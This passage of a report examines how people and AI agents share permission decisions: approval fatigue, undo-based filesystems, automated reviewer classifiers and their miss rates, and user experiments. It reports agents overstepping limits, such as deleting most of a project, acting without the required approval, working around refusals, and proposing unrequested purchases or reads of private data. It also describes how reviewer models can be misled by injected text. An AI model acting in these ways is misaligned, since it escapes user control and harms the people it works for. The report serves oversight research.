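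With return of control, Bedrock gives the proposed call to the application instead of running it. The application can show the details in a form, where the employee changes the start date to Monday. The application then runs the corrected request.

Editing a request can invalidate checks the agent has already made. In AWS's example, an employee with five days of leave asks for three, and the agent confirms that the balance is sufficient. The employee then changes the number in the form from three to 100. Only the booking system can catch this, because the agent checked the earlier number.

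For the invoice, user confirmation would let the finance clerk stop the payment to the new account. Return of control would also let the clerk enter the registered account and pay the supplier. The payment server would then have to check the edited call against the firm's policy, since the clerk might type 42,000 by mistake.

Return of control takes more programming. It also applies to a whole group of functions, so a developer who wants the agent to look up invoices without interruption has to put the lookup function in a separate group.

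According to AWS, both forms work best when the application's user is also the approver. If Alice makes a request that the finance department must approve, AWS suggests a workflow that pauses and issues a token for the pending decision. A separate approval application shows the request to the reviewer and returns the token with the answer.

### What 290 reports show about approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without examining them after seeing many approval prompts. A single instruction to a coding agent, such as "refactor the authentication module", can trigger dozens of these prompts, according to Wang and colleagues.

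Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, mostly from GitHub issues, dated between February 2024 and March 2026. Of the 290, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that nobody had shown to cause damage. The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand to define their categories. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its labels.

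Problems with user review were a contributing cause in 105 of the reports, fewer than model errors (168) or failures of the surrounding software (218). In 80 of the 105, actions were approved automatically, for instance because the user had switched on "YOLO mode", which turns off all prompts. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to make a decision. Some reports fell into both groups.

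Better wording would not have directly helped in the 80 cases of automatic approval, because nobody was reading the prompts. Zhong and colleagues explain that people accept the risk of automatic approval because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

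Uninformative prompts can lead users to approve more than they intend. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a single word in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense shell script and an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files directly. Choosing that option would have approved later `sed -i` edits as well as the one-word change.

The reports are evidence of how approval fails, but they do not show how often it fails. Zhong and colleagues looked for cases of misuse, so their collection leaves out prompts that prevented harm and sessions without prompts in which nothing went wrong.

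### Replacing a prompt with undo

Where the reports made clear whether the damage could be repaired, 40% described permanent loss or an effect that nobody could reverse. Zhong and colleagues therefore built YoloFS, a filesystem that keeps an agent's changes reversible until the user accepts them. A session works as follows:

1. The agent runs a command without asking. YoloFS stores any changes separately and leaves the real files as they were, although the agent sees the changed versions.
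2. After the command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. If the agent notices damage, it can return to an earlier snapshot.
3. At the end, the user reviews the combined changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them.

Undo cannot help once an agent has read a secret, so YoloFS still asks the user before allowing access to sensitive locations. If an agent builds a program and a malicious component in it tries to read the user's private key, YoloFS pauses the command and asks about that file by name, so the user doesn't have to work out from the build command what might happen. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access.

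Zhong and colleagues tested this with 11 tasks in which a routine command caused hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, the real files stayed intact in all 11, and the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight.

In the remaining three, the agent accepted the changes as normal. For example, a setup script overwrote two configuration files, and the agent concluded that this was expected during installation. The user could still have rejected the changes at the final review, but the tests did not include real users, so it is unclear how many would have noticed.

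On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time and needed an average of 0.4 answers from the user per task. Without YoloFS, it succeeded 98% of the time and needed 0.9 answers. Codex, which uses a sandbox, completed every task and needed 0.4 answers. The answer counts include only those the agent needed to continue, so they exclude the final review. After a long session, that review could cover hundreds of files, and a tired user might accept them all without looking.

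YoloFS cannot take back a payment, because it controls only files. The firm could apply the same idea by having the payment server prepare payments during the day and release them after the finance staff have reviewed the list. An urgent payment would still need approval before it went out.

### How software practitioners decide

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how people who use agents in software work respond to permission requests. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and used the results to design a survey, which 115 others completed. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permissions, and the other eight had not noticed agents asking for permission.

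Only 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. The share who said they had become less careful over time was also 33.6%. Yet 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, which suggests that some respondents overestimate how careful they are.

People also stop reading for reasons other than fatigue. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver a piece of work and checked only whether the result ran. Others relax because the agent works in a sandbox or has performed well before.

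Some requests still get attention. About three-quarters (76.6%) look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Respondents also reported fairly clear limits:

| Request or circumstance | Response | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
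| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| Request that does not fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Full administrator rights | Would never grant | 56.1% |

By these standards, many respondents would stop Alice's assistant before it found the invoice, because finding it requires reading her email. But coding agents rarely need access to email, so people who use agents for office work may answer differently.

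A refusal can also be ambiguous. One interview participant turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on working. The participant couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the finance clerk refuses a payment of 4,200 euros to the new account, the assistant might propose two payments of 2,100 euros instead. Refusing all payments to that account would prevent both.

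The study relies on what people remember and choose to report. Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong opinions about agents may be overrepresented. (Yan's experiment with 113 participants recorded actual decisions.)

### Fewer, clearer and better-protected approvals

The most direct response to fatigue is to ask reviewers for approval less often. Bengio and colleagues report that Microsoft wants only higher-impact or uncertain actions to reach a reviewer, which is how the firm's payment rules already work. They also describe graduated autonomy, in which approval requirements loosen as an agent proves reliable.

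Software should be cautious about using past approvals to decide which prompts to drop. Salerno and colleagues argue that people may approve repeatedly out of habit or because of a deadline. They cite Claude Code, whose users approve 93% of prompts. We can't tell from that rate alone whether users read the prompts, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

Users can also supervise an agent without approving every step. Anthropic's data, as summarised by Bengio and colleagues, suggest that experienced users use automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. This kind of supervision works for a long programming task, but a payment may go through before anyone can interrupt it.

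Prompts can also give reviewers more information. Salerno and colleagues recommend stating whether an action can be undone and how, with stronger warnings or a second confirmation for actions that can't. AWS wants reviewers to see the agent's reasoning, its sources and the possible consequences, with the key facts highlighted. Highlighting matters because 42.1% of survey respondents said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning when they are short of time, tired or given too much information. Wang and colleagues note that simpler language, fewer warnings and safe defaults made people much more likely to heed security warnings in web browsers.

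The system also needs evidence that a person answered the permission request. An agent that controls the mouse could click "Allow" on its own request. YoloFS prevents this by identifying which programs run inside the agent's environment and rejecting their attempts to answer permission requests, change rules or commit files. AWS recommends recording the reviewer's identity, the decision and the time, and suggests a separate channel or several reviewers for riskier actions.

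For instance, the finance clerk could confirm the payment in a phone app that the assistant cannot reach. The app would have to display the amount and account number so that the clerk can see what they are approving. The confirmation would be good evidence of who approved the payment, though the clerk could still tap the button without reading the details.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. In the passages that Bengio and colleagues quote, the overseer must be able to "intervene in the operation" or stop the system, and to "disregard, override or reverse the output". An approval prompt before each action would meet only part of these requirements. It lets a person block a payment, but not stop an agent that is already running or reverse what it has done.

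These duties do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed most obligations for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. An assistant that only pays suppliers is probably not high-risk, but one that also screens the firm's job applicants probably is.

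## Review by a model in the person's place

Approval prompts protect only people who read them, and many users of coding agents stop reading them. In automated review, a second model decides whether a proposed action may run, and the user hears about it only if that model keeps blocking actions. Anthropic offers this as auto mode in Claude Code, and OpenAI as auto-review in Codex. Both companies built their reviewers mainly for programming work, but a firm could use the same design to review payments.

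### How auto mode decides

Most tool calls never reach the reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that read-only tools run immediately, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can check and reverse later. Auto mode keeps the user's narrow permission rules, such as one that allows a code formatter, but suspends broader ones, such as a blanket permission to run Python, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the review. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services, goes to the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls a classifier.

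The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so the agent cannot argue for an action by claiming, for example, that the user approved it earlier. It also removes the results of tool calls, because hostile text usually enters through them. When Anthropic left both in, the classifier was worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

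The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it answers. Claude Code blocks the action only if the second decision is also to block.

Anthropic's current documentation arranges the classifier's rules in four tiers:

1. Some rules block an action whatever the user says, such as the rule against sending private data to outsiders.
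2. Others block destructive actions by default, such as a force-push, which overwrites the history of a code branch on the server.
3. Listed exceptions can lift a default block.
4. The user can also lift a default block by describing the exact action. "Force-push this branch" is enough, but "clean up the repo" is not.

When the classifier refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the process.

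Sub-agents need extra checks because their instructions come from the main agent but look like a user's request to the classifier. The classifier therefore examines the task when the main agent hands it over, while the user's own messages are still available for comparison. It examines the sub-agent's actions again at the end, in case something the sub-agent read has diverted it from the task.

A user who wants to approve certain actions personally can write an "ask" rule, which Claude Code applies before the classifier. These rules match the text of a command, so a rule for commands that begin with `git push` does not cover `git -C <dir> push`, which pushes from another folder.

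### How auto-review differs

Codex works inside a sandbox, and its reviewer handles only requests to go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, users would have had to answer all 720 requests.

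The Codex reviewer also receives more material than Claude Code's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look things up itself without changing anything. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may refuse it again.

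In the invoice example, a reviewer like the one in auto mode would receive Alice's request and the proposed payment of 4,200 euros to the account ending in 7702. It would not receive the email or the supplier register, so it could not determine where the account number came from. It could refuse because Alice named no account, but then it would also refuse a payment to the registered account. A reviewer like the one in Codex could detect that the email and the register don't match, but it would also read the email's claim that the supplier has changed banks, and might accept it.

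### Published error rates

A reviewer can err by blocking a harmless action or by letting a dangerous one through. Both companies have published rates for each kind of error.

| Company | Cases tested | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10,000 real tool calls by its employees | Harmless action blocked | 0.4% |
| Anthropic | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous action allowed | 17% |
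| Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders | Dangerous action allowed | 5.7% |
| OpenAI | Real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved | Request refused | 0.9% |
| OpenAI | Synthetic actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous action allowed | 9.7% |
| OpenAI | Synthetic prompt injections of three kinds | Dangerous action allowed | 0.7% |

The companies used different cases, so the table can't be used to rank the two products. OpenAI's 0.7% also excludes attacks involving destructive deletions and data tampering. When Trębacz and colleagues included these, the rate rose to 9.8%, although they consider most of the additional misses minor.

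Anthropic reports that the quick decision alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of the real actions that went too far. Adding the second look removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it raised the misses to 17% because it released some actions that the quick decision had rightly stopped. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

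In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a PR is a proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force-push, or treated one earlier approval as covering a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording whose benefit outweighed the other errors it caused.

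Whether these rates are acceptable depends on how well people would do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which a research vendor replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 13.6% of cases, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers knew they were in a study and were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by clicking "Allow". The gap is still large enough to be good evidence that a model catches obvious dangers more reliably than people clicking through prompts. The experiment does not show that a model does better than a careful reviewer, and Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

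Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Outside firms that tested the reviewers for Anthropic found that both products let some simulated attacks through.

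### Predicting an answer and making the right decision

AutoPermissions, a research system by Wu and colleagues, uses a model to predict what the user would decide. Its developers first studied what influences people's decisions about giving agents access to data. According to Salerno and colleagues, the system predicts each decision from the context of the request and the user's earlier decisions. Wang and colleagues report that its predictions were 85.1% accurate.

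That figure measures agreement with the user. Let ŷ be the system's prediction, y the user's answer and c the correct decision. Accuracy in this sense is

P(ŷ = y),

whereas a firm that wants to prevent harm needs a high value of

P(ŷ = c).

A model that accurately predicts users' decisions will usually decide correctly only if the users do. In Anthropic's experiment, a program that predicted every tester perfectly would have approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a program that always answered "yes" would predict their decisions with 97% accuracy without blocking any command.

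OpenAI's figure for refused requests has a similar weakness. It counts a refusal as an error whenever the user had approved the request, even if the user approved it without reading it.

Prediction works better when the user's wishes determine the right answer. If Alice usually lets the assistant give her phone number to couriers, a system that predicts she will do so again is probably making the right decision. But predicting what Alice would click does not establish whether an account belongs to the print shop.

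### The argument that people cannot be removed

Wang and colleagues argue that automated review can help people make security decisions but cannot replace them. They give five reasons.

**Requests are imprecise.** A reviewing model compares an action with the user's request, so a vague request such as "fix this bug" makes every comparison uncertain. Automated review is still possible, because a reviewer can treat anything the user has not mentioned as forbidden. Anthropic instructs its classifier to do this, but the 17% of misses shows that the classifier does not always follow the instruction. A stricter reviewer would miss less but would interrupt more legitimate work.

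**Only the user can resolve some ambiguity.** Wang and colleagues cite research by Malaviya and colleagues in which the right answer to the same question depended on who was asking and why. This is the most convincing of the five reasons, because even a better model could not supply a preference that nobody has expressed. However, it shows only that someone has to supply the missing information, and they can do that long before the agent acts. A firm can tell auto mode which servers it trusts, or keep a register of suppliers' bank accounts. The user may also lack the information. Alice doesn't know whether the print shop has changed banks, so asking her would not settle the question.

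**Reviewing models can be misled.** When one language model reviews another's actions, text that manipulates the agent may also manipulate the reviewer. Wang and colleagues call this a circular dependency and expect it to persist as models improve. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead auto-review into approving commands. Hostile text usually arrives in tool results, which auto mode withholds from the reviewer, but the agent can still copy some of it into a tool call. Wang and colleagues also cite a study in which models trained as judges became much less accurate on unfamiliar material. This is weak evidence about Claude Code and Codex, which use general-purpose models as reviewers. People can be deceived too, as the finance clerk might be by the supplier's email.

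**Permissions that users state directly are more reliable than permissions a model infers.** If a user allows an agent to read only the project folder, software can check every read without interpreting anything. A model deciding whether reading a system file helps to fix a web application has to guess. However, software can enforce a rule perfectly even when the rule does not express what its author wants. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands, often one so broad that it let the agent run almost anything. According to Salerno and colleagues, Yan's experiment found that user-written policies blocked less overreach than either approval of each action or automated review.

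The user's wishes are also not always the right standard. Michael and Roesner give the example of a customer service agent, which must not let customers decide what it may do for them. Similarly, Alice may sincerely want to pay the new account, but that decision belongs to the finance staff.

**Industry has converged on human controls.** All 21 production systems that Wang and colleagues surveyed relied on some form of human control, and none used "intent anchoring", which means checking an agent's actions against what the user's request implies. They infer from this that people provide reliability that models cannot yet match. But companies choose features for other reasons too. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers may not value a check they cannot see, and that a refusal with no visible cause is hard to explain. Either reason would keep intent anchoring out of products even if it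 worked well.

### Did the survey miss automated reviewers?

The count of zero describes the market as of April 2026. In late May and early June, Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents and found signs of automated review in two, Codex and the Claude chatbot. In Codex, it was optional and off by default.

This was harder to notice in Claude. Michael and Roesner had set the tool for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking, and a log recorded that the call required no approval. Claude said that it had inferred permission from their request, but the log is better evidence than Claude's explanation. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. Users could not turn it off without blocking the tool.

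The survey may have missed Codex's reviewer because it closed before OpenAI released auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues wrote on 30 April that the release had come the week before. Dates do not explain why the survey omitted auto mode, because Claude Code was one of its 21 systems and Anthropic had published its engineering article on 25 March. Auto mode was new, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes it as a research preview for customers on the Team plan.

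The definition of intent anchoring does not clearly exclude auto mode either. Wang and colleagues define it as checking actions against the person's ordinary request, without requiring a separate security step from them. Auto mode closely matches this, since its classifier "decides whether the action matches what you asked for", according to the launch documentation Willison quotes in *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

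Wang and colleagues classify TaskShield, a research system in which a model compares each step with the user's request, as intent anchoring, and they give no reason to treat auto mode differently. One could still argue that auto mode belongs in another category, because the user has to switch it on and can write rules for it, or that it counts as runtime approval with a model as the approver. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these categories overlap. They do not mention auto mode, and the Claude Code documents they cite date from 2025, so they most likely overlooked it. If so, the count was already wrong in April.

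Michael and Roesner use a broader category for any model that judges whether an action is allowed. It includes a safety check in ChatGPT that refused to send an email worded like a prompt injection. That check would not count as intent anchoring, but auto mode and auto-review both compare actions with what the user asked for, so the broader category does not explain the disagreement about them.

A narrower version of the claim is still true, because neither product relies on inferred intent alone. Both combine it with fixed rules and return to the user after repeated refusals. But the market has moved further from the pattern Wang and colleagues described. In May, a person was still the default reviewer in Codex, according to OpenAI's documentation. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, and announced on 22 October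 that most Claude apps would follow.

Wang and colleagues would let models draft rules and filter routine requests, as long as a person makes the final decision. In auto mode, people can still write the rules, but the model makes the final decision on most of the commands that reach the classifier.

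## Comparing the ways people and agents share decisions

Approval prompts and automated review are two of six common ways to divide decisions between a person and an agent. They differ in who decides whether an action may take effect, and when.

| Approach | Who decides | When | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | A person | Just before the action | A finance clerk allows one payment of 4,200 euros |
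| Approval of a plan | A person | Before the agent starts work | Alice approves "find the invoice, check the register, pay" |
| Standing rules | A person, through rules that software applies | Before the task | "Never pay an account that isn't in the register" |
| Fixed boundaries | Whoever sets up the agent | Before the agent runs at all | The assistant has no tool for changing the register |
| Automated review with escalation | A model, which refers some cases to a person | Just before the action | The model allows most payments and asks the clerk about unusual ones |
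| Acting first, with later inspection | A person | After the agent has acted | The finance staff release the day's prepared payments in the evening |

People who set rules in advance are interrupted less often, but they know less when they decide. Someone who writes a standing rule in January cannot know about an email that arrives in June. Someone who reviews the work afterwards can see everything the agent did, but can only correct what is still reversible.

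### From operator to observer

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles for the user, ordered from least to most agent autonomy. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent. A consultant lets the agent lead but answers its questions about preferences and specialist matters. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something risky. An observer watches the agent and can stop it.

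Plan approval matches the role of a collaborator, escalation matches that of an approver, and later inspection matches that of an observer. Approval of each action doesn't match any role exactly, because the person only says yes or no, like an approver, but is interrupted about as often as an operator.

Boundaries can limit an agent whatever role the person has, so the role alone does not determine the risk. Alice can safely be an observer if the assistant can only read invoices, but she may be at greater risk if it has full access to the firm's bank account, even if she approves every call.

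Magentic-UI, a research prototype for web tasks that Microsoft released in 2025, combines several approaches. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it before work begins. During the work, "action guards" pause the agent before steps that may be hard to undo. Developers mark some kinds of action as always or never needing approval, and a language model classifies the rest. Alice would need both the plan and the guards for her invoice. The plan could include a step for checking the register, but it would not yet contain an account number, so she would see where the money was going only when a guard paused the payment.

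### What 21 products used

As of April 2026, Wang and colleagues counted how many of 21 production systems used each of five mechanisms, and how many research papers proposed one.

| Mechanism | Production systems | Research papers |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries on tools, files and networks | 16 | 4 |
| Runtime approval | 15 | 5 |
| Policies | 14 | 13 |
| Trust labels | 0 | 8 |
| Checking actions against the user's intent | 0 | 5 |

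The last count, zero, probably omits Claude Code's auto mode. The first three counts add up to 45, or about two mechanisms per system on average, so most products combine approaches.

The count for policies overstates how many products enforce standing rules, because it includes files of plain-language instructions, such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md, which the model is only expected to follow. Wang and colleagues found that users without programming skills mostly write rules of this kind, while the rules that software enforces reliably usually require a developer or an administrator. Users who can't program therefore tend to get the weakest enforcement, although they most need rules to be simple.

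Boundaries have a different weakness. Products often enforce them in two or three layers, such as a list of blocked commands inside a sandbox, but the layers do not stop an agent's access from growing during a session. No product shows the user how much access has built up. A boundary that stays fixed from the start, such as an isolated virtual machine, prevents this growth but is less flexible.

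Wang and colleagues rate runtime approval as a strong guarantee that puts a heavy burden on users. In practice, the strength of the guarantee depends on how often users refuse actions they did not ask for.

### An experiment with 113 people

Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions, which covered email and calendar work, a trip to the airport and an evening of tidying up. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. The assistant proposed these seven on its own initiative, with no attacker involved.

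Each participant worked under one of three arrangements. The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let some actions run and referred the others to the participant. Participants in the third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

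| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, users' own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). The groups completed similar numbers of required actions. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time overall in such a short session.

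The 53.9% for automated review reflects the participants' decisions, not how well the model detected overreach. The model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46.1% of them. It also referred three actions that the tasks required: binning a promotional email, booking a $35 airport ride and deleting a duplicate itinerary. If it had refused the actions it referred, it would have blocked all the overreach but left three of the 11 required actions undone. This was one set of decisions about 18 fairly clear cases, and the error rates that Anthropic and OpenAI publish suggest that a model would miss some overreach in real work.

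### Why users' own rules did worse

The 35 people in the third group set 140 rules between them. Of these, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Because an "ask" rule leaves the decision for later, participants still had to make most decisions when prompted.

Together, the 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions, seven each:

- "Ask" rules turned 199 of them into prompts, and people approved 133 and refused 66.
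- "Allow" rules let 15 run automatically.
- "Never" rules blocked 31.

People had approved by hand 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. "Allow" and "never" rules together blocked 31 of the 46 overreach actions they covered, or 67%, while people refused only 33% of the overreach actions they were prompted about. The people who wrote firm rules may have been more cautious, so this comparison does not prove that the same rules would have helped everyone.

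The third group approved each of the seven actions more often than the other groups did:

| Overreach action | Approval of each action | Automated review | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Add 12-dollar travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
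| Buy a 25-dollar lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

The comparison is not quite fair, because the third group received prompts only for actions under an "ask" rule. People who had chosen "never" had already removed some actions that they would probably have refused. But this cannot explain the whole gap. If the third group had received prompts for all 245 actions and refused every one that its rules settled in advance, it would still have approved 133, or 54%, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve each action.

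Yan's data do not explain why people approved more after writing rules. Fatigue is an unlikely reason, because the group with the most prompts approved the smallest share of overreach. People who have just set rules may feel that they have already made the important decisions, but the experiment did not test this. Participants felt equally in control under all three arrangements, so their sense of control did not indicate how much overreach they approved.

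The popularity of "ask" is easier to understand, because three of the four categories contained both required and unwanted actions. In those categories, "never" would have blocked useful work and "allow" would have permitted the unwanted actions. Before the task, each participant had judged two examples from every category. When someone answered the two examples differently, their rule for that category was usually "ask" (53 of 66 cases).

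But coarse categories are only part of the explanation. Both actions involving private information were overreach, so "never" would not have blocked any legitimate action in that category. Yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask", though they could not have known which actions would come up. People also approved actions that they had earlier said they would never allow. Of the overreach actions that reached them as prompts, 56 matched an example they had judged as "never", and they approved 24 of those.

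### How far the result reaches

The tasks were scripted, and no real money or data was at risk. A typical office worker who supervises an agent for months may behave differently from a participant paid 10 dollars for a session of about 11 minutes.

Yan is the study's only author and ran it without an institution or a formal ethics review. The analysis followed a plan registered in advance, and Yan published the data and code, which makes the results easier to check.

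Assignment was only partly random, because late in recruitment Yan assigned every new participant to the group that wrote rules, to bring it closer in size to the others. A second analysis of only the people recruited before that change found slightly larger differences (25.0 and 19.0 points), but it included only 16 people who wrote rules. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from approval of each action was statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the difference from automated review was not (adjusted p = 0.068). This version of user-written rules therefore fairly likely blocked less overreach than approval of each action, but it is less certain that it did worse than automated review.

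Overreach is not always harmful. Yan counted any action outside the assigned tasks as overreach, but someone who approves a lounge pass may want one. Almost everyone approved the call to the airport, which looks more like a helpful suggestion than a breach. The results for private messages and the deleted timesheet are more worrying because the possible harm is greater and harder to reverse.

The experiment also provides little evidence about rules that a firm's administrators write. The finance department knows which accounts are registered and can forbid payments to all others without predicting what Alice will want. Participants had only four broad categories and could not limit a rule to one recipient or amount.

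### Making standing rules more decisive

Yan recommends showing users which actions would trigger prompts, and how often, before they choose "ask". Software could also suggest narrower rules based on past decisions. If Alice repeatedly approves messages to one courier, the software could offer to allow those automatically while still asking about new recipients.

A suggested rule needs as much care as any other. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test system for comparing ways of involving users in permission decisions. One of its six "permission assistants" turns a single decision into a broader rule. Yan notes that, in the tests, a rule that suited one case did not always fit a later one. If the finance clerk approves a print shop's new account after phoning the supplier, a rule that allows payments to that account may be sensible, but one that allows any supplier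 to change its account by email would expose the business to fraud.

Brigham and colleagues tested the six assistants in three scenarios with three simulated users. User input could significantly improve privacy and security, and AI support for users' decisions could reduce their mental effort. No design was best in every context. They give the example of someone who emails an agent to ask for the details of a family reunion. Often only the user can tell whether the sender is a relative or a stranger. Simulated users are useful for comparing many designs under the same conditions, but the claim about mental effort still needs testing with people.

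Rules about consequences also depend on software recognising those consequences. Yan's proxy, which is separate from the experiment, uses a language model to classify tools by whether they can spend, send or delete, based on their names, descriptions and inputs. In a test on 100 tools it had not seen before, all of its labels for a tool matched human judgement 69% of the time. In a simulation on the full set of 120 tools, "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. The experiment used labels that Yan had checked in advance, so these errors did not affect its results.

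### Five commercial agents

Users can also misjudge how well they are protected because a product doesn't behave as its settings suggest. Michael and Roesner looked for such mismatches in the five commercial agents they tried, using new accounts in clean environments. They granted each agent a few permissions if it offered any, gave it tasks under every available setting, and then withdrew the permissions to check whether access ended.

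| Agent | What the user could control | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" | It sometimes approved a call itself under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork, which works with files on the user's computer | Access to a folder, including permission to delete | The app offered no way to revoke access already granted |
| ChatGPT in chat mode | Approval of each action | Users could not approve actions in advance |
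| ChatGPT in agent mode, which controls a remote browser | No permissions | It used Gmail without asking for permission |
| Codex | Approval settings for the session | Automated review covered either every tool or none |

The email draft that Claude created without asking did little harm by itself, but it showed that "Needs approval" did not guarantee that Claude would ask a person.

In Cowork, a new session started without the old permissions, but the earlier session stayed in the app's history and regained its access when the user reopened it. Michael and Roesner found no way to end that access permanently other than uninstalling the app or using an operating system control, where one exists. If Alice lets Cowork tidy a folder of invoices in May and reopens that session in August, Cowork can still delete files there.

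In chat mode, ChatGPT required the user to approve each action on Gmail, but in agent mode its browser could open the same mailbox with no permission setting. AC4A's resource permissions are designed to close this kind of gap.

These observations cover a few tasks in products whose internal workings are secret, and the companies may have changed the products since. Most of the commercial agents at least let users revise some permissions later, but only six of the 21 systems in Michael and Roesner's survey clearly did, and two of those allowed changes only between sessions.

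### Matching the approach to the action

Whether to ask a person about an action depends on how much harm a prompt is likely to prevent. Let p be the probability that the action is wrong, L the loss if it goes ahead, d the share of wrong actions that the person would refuse, and c the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile if

p · d · L > c.

Suppose 1% of payments to changed accounts are fraudulent and a careful clerk catches 60% of them. For an invoice of 4,200 euros, asking the clerk for approval prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.6 × 4,200 = 25.20 euros, which probably justifies a minute of the clerk's time. If the clerk approves almost everything and catches only 10%, the benefit falls to 4.20 euros. Each unnecessary prompt may also make the clerk less likely to catch a problem at the next one, so firms should save prompts for actions where they matter.

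This calculation treats each action separately and leaves out the other ways to control it. The table below also covers whether someone can undo the action and whether a rule can describe it in advance.

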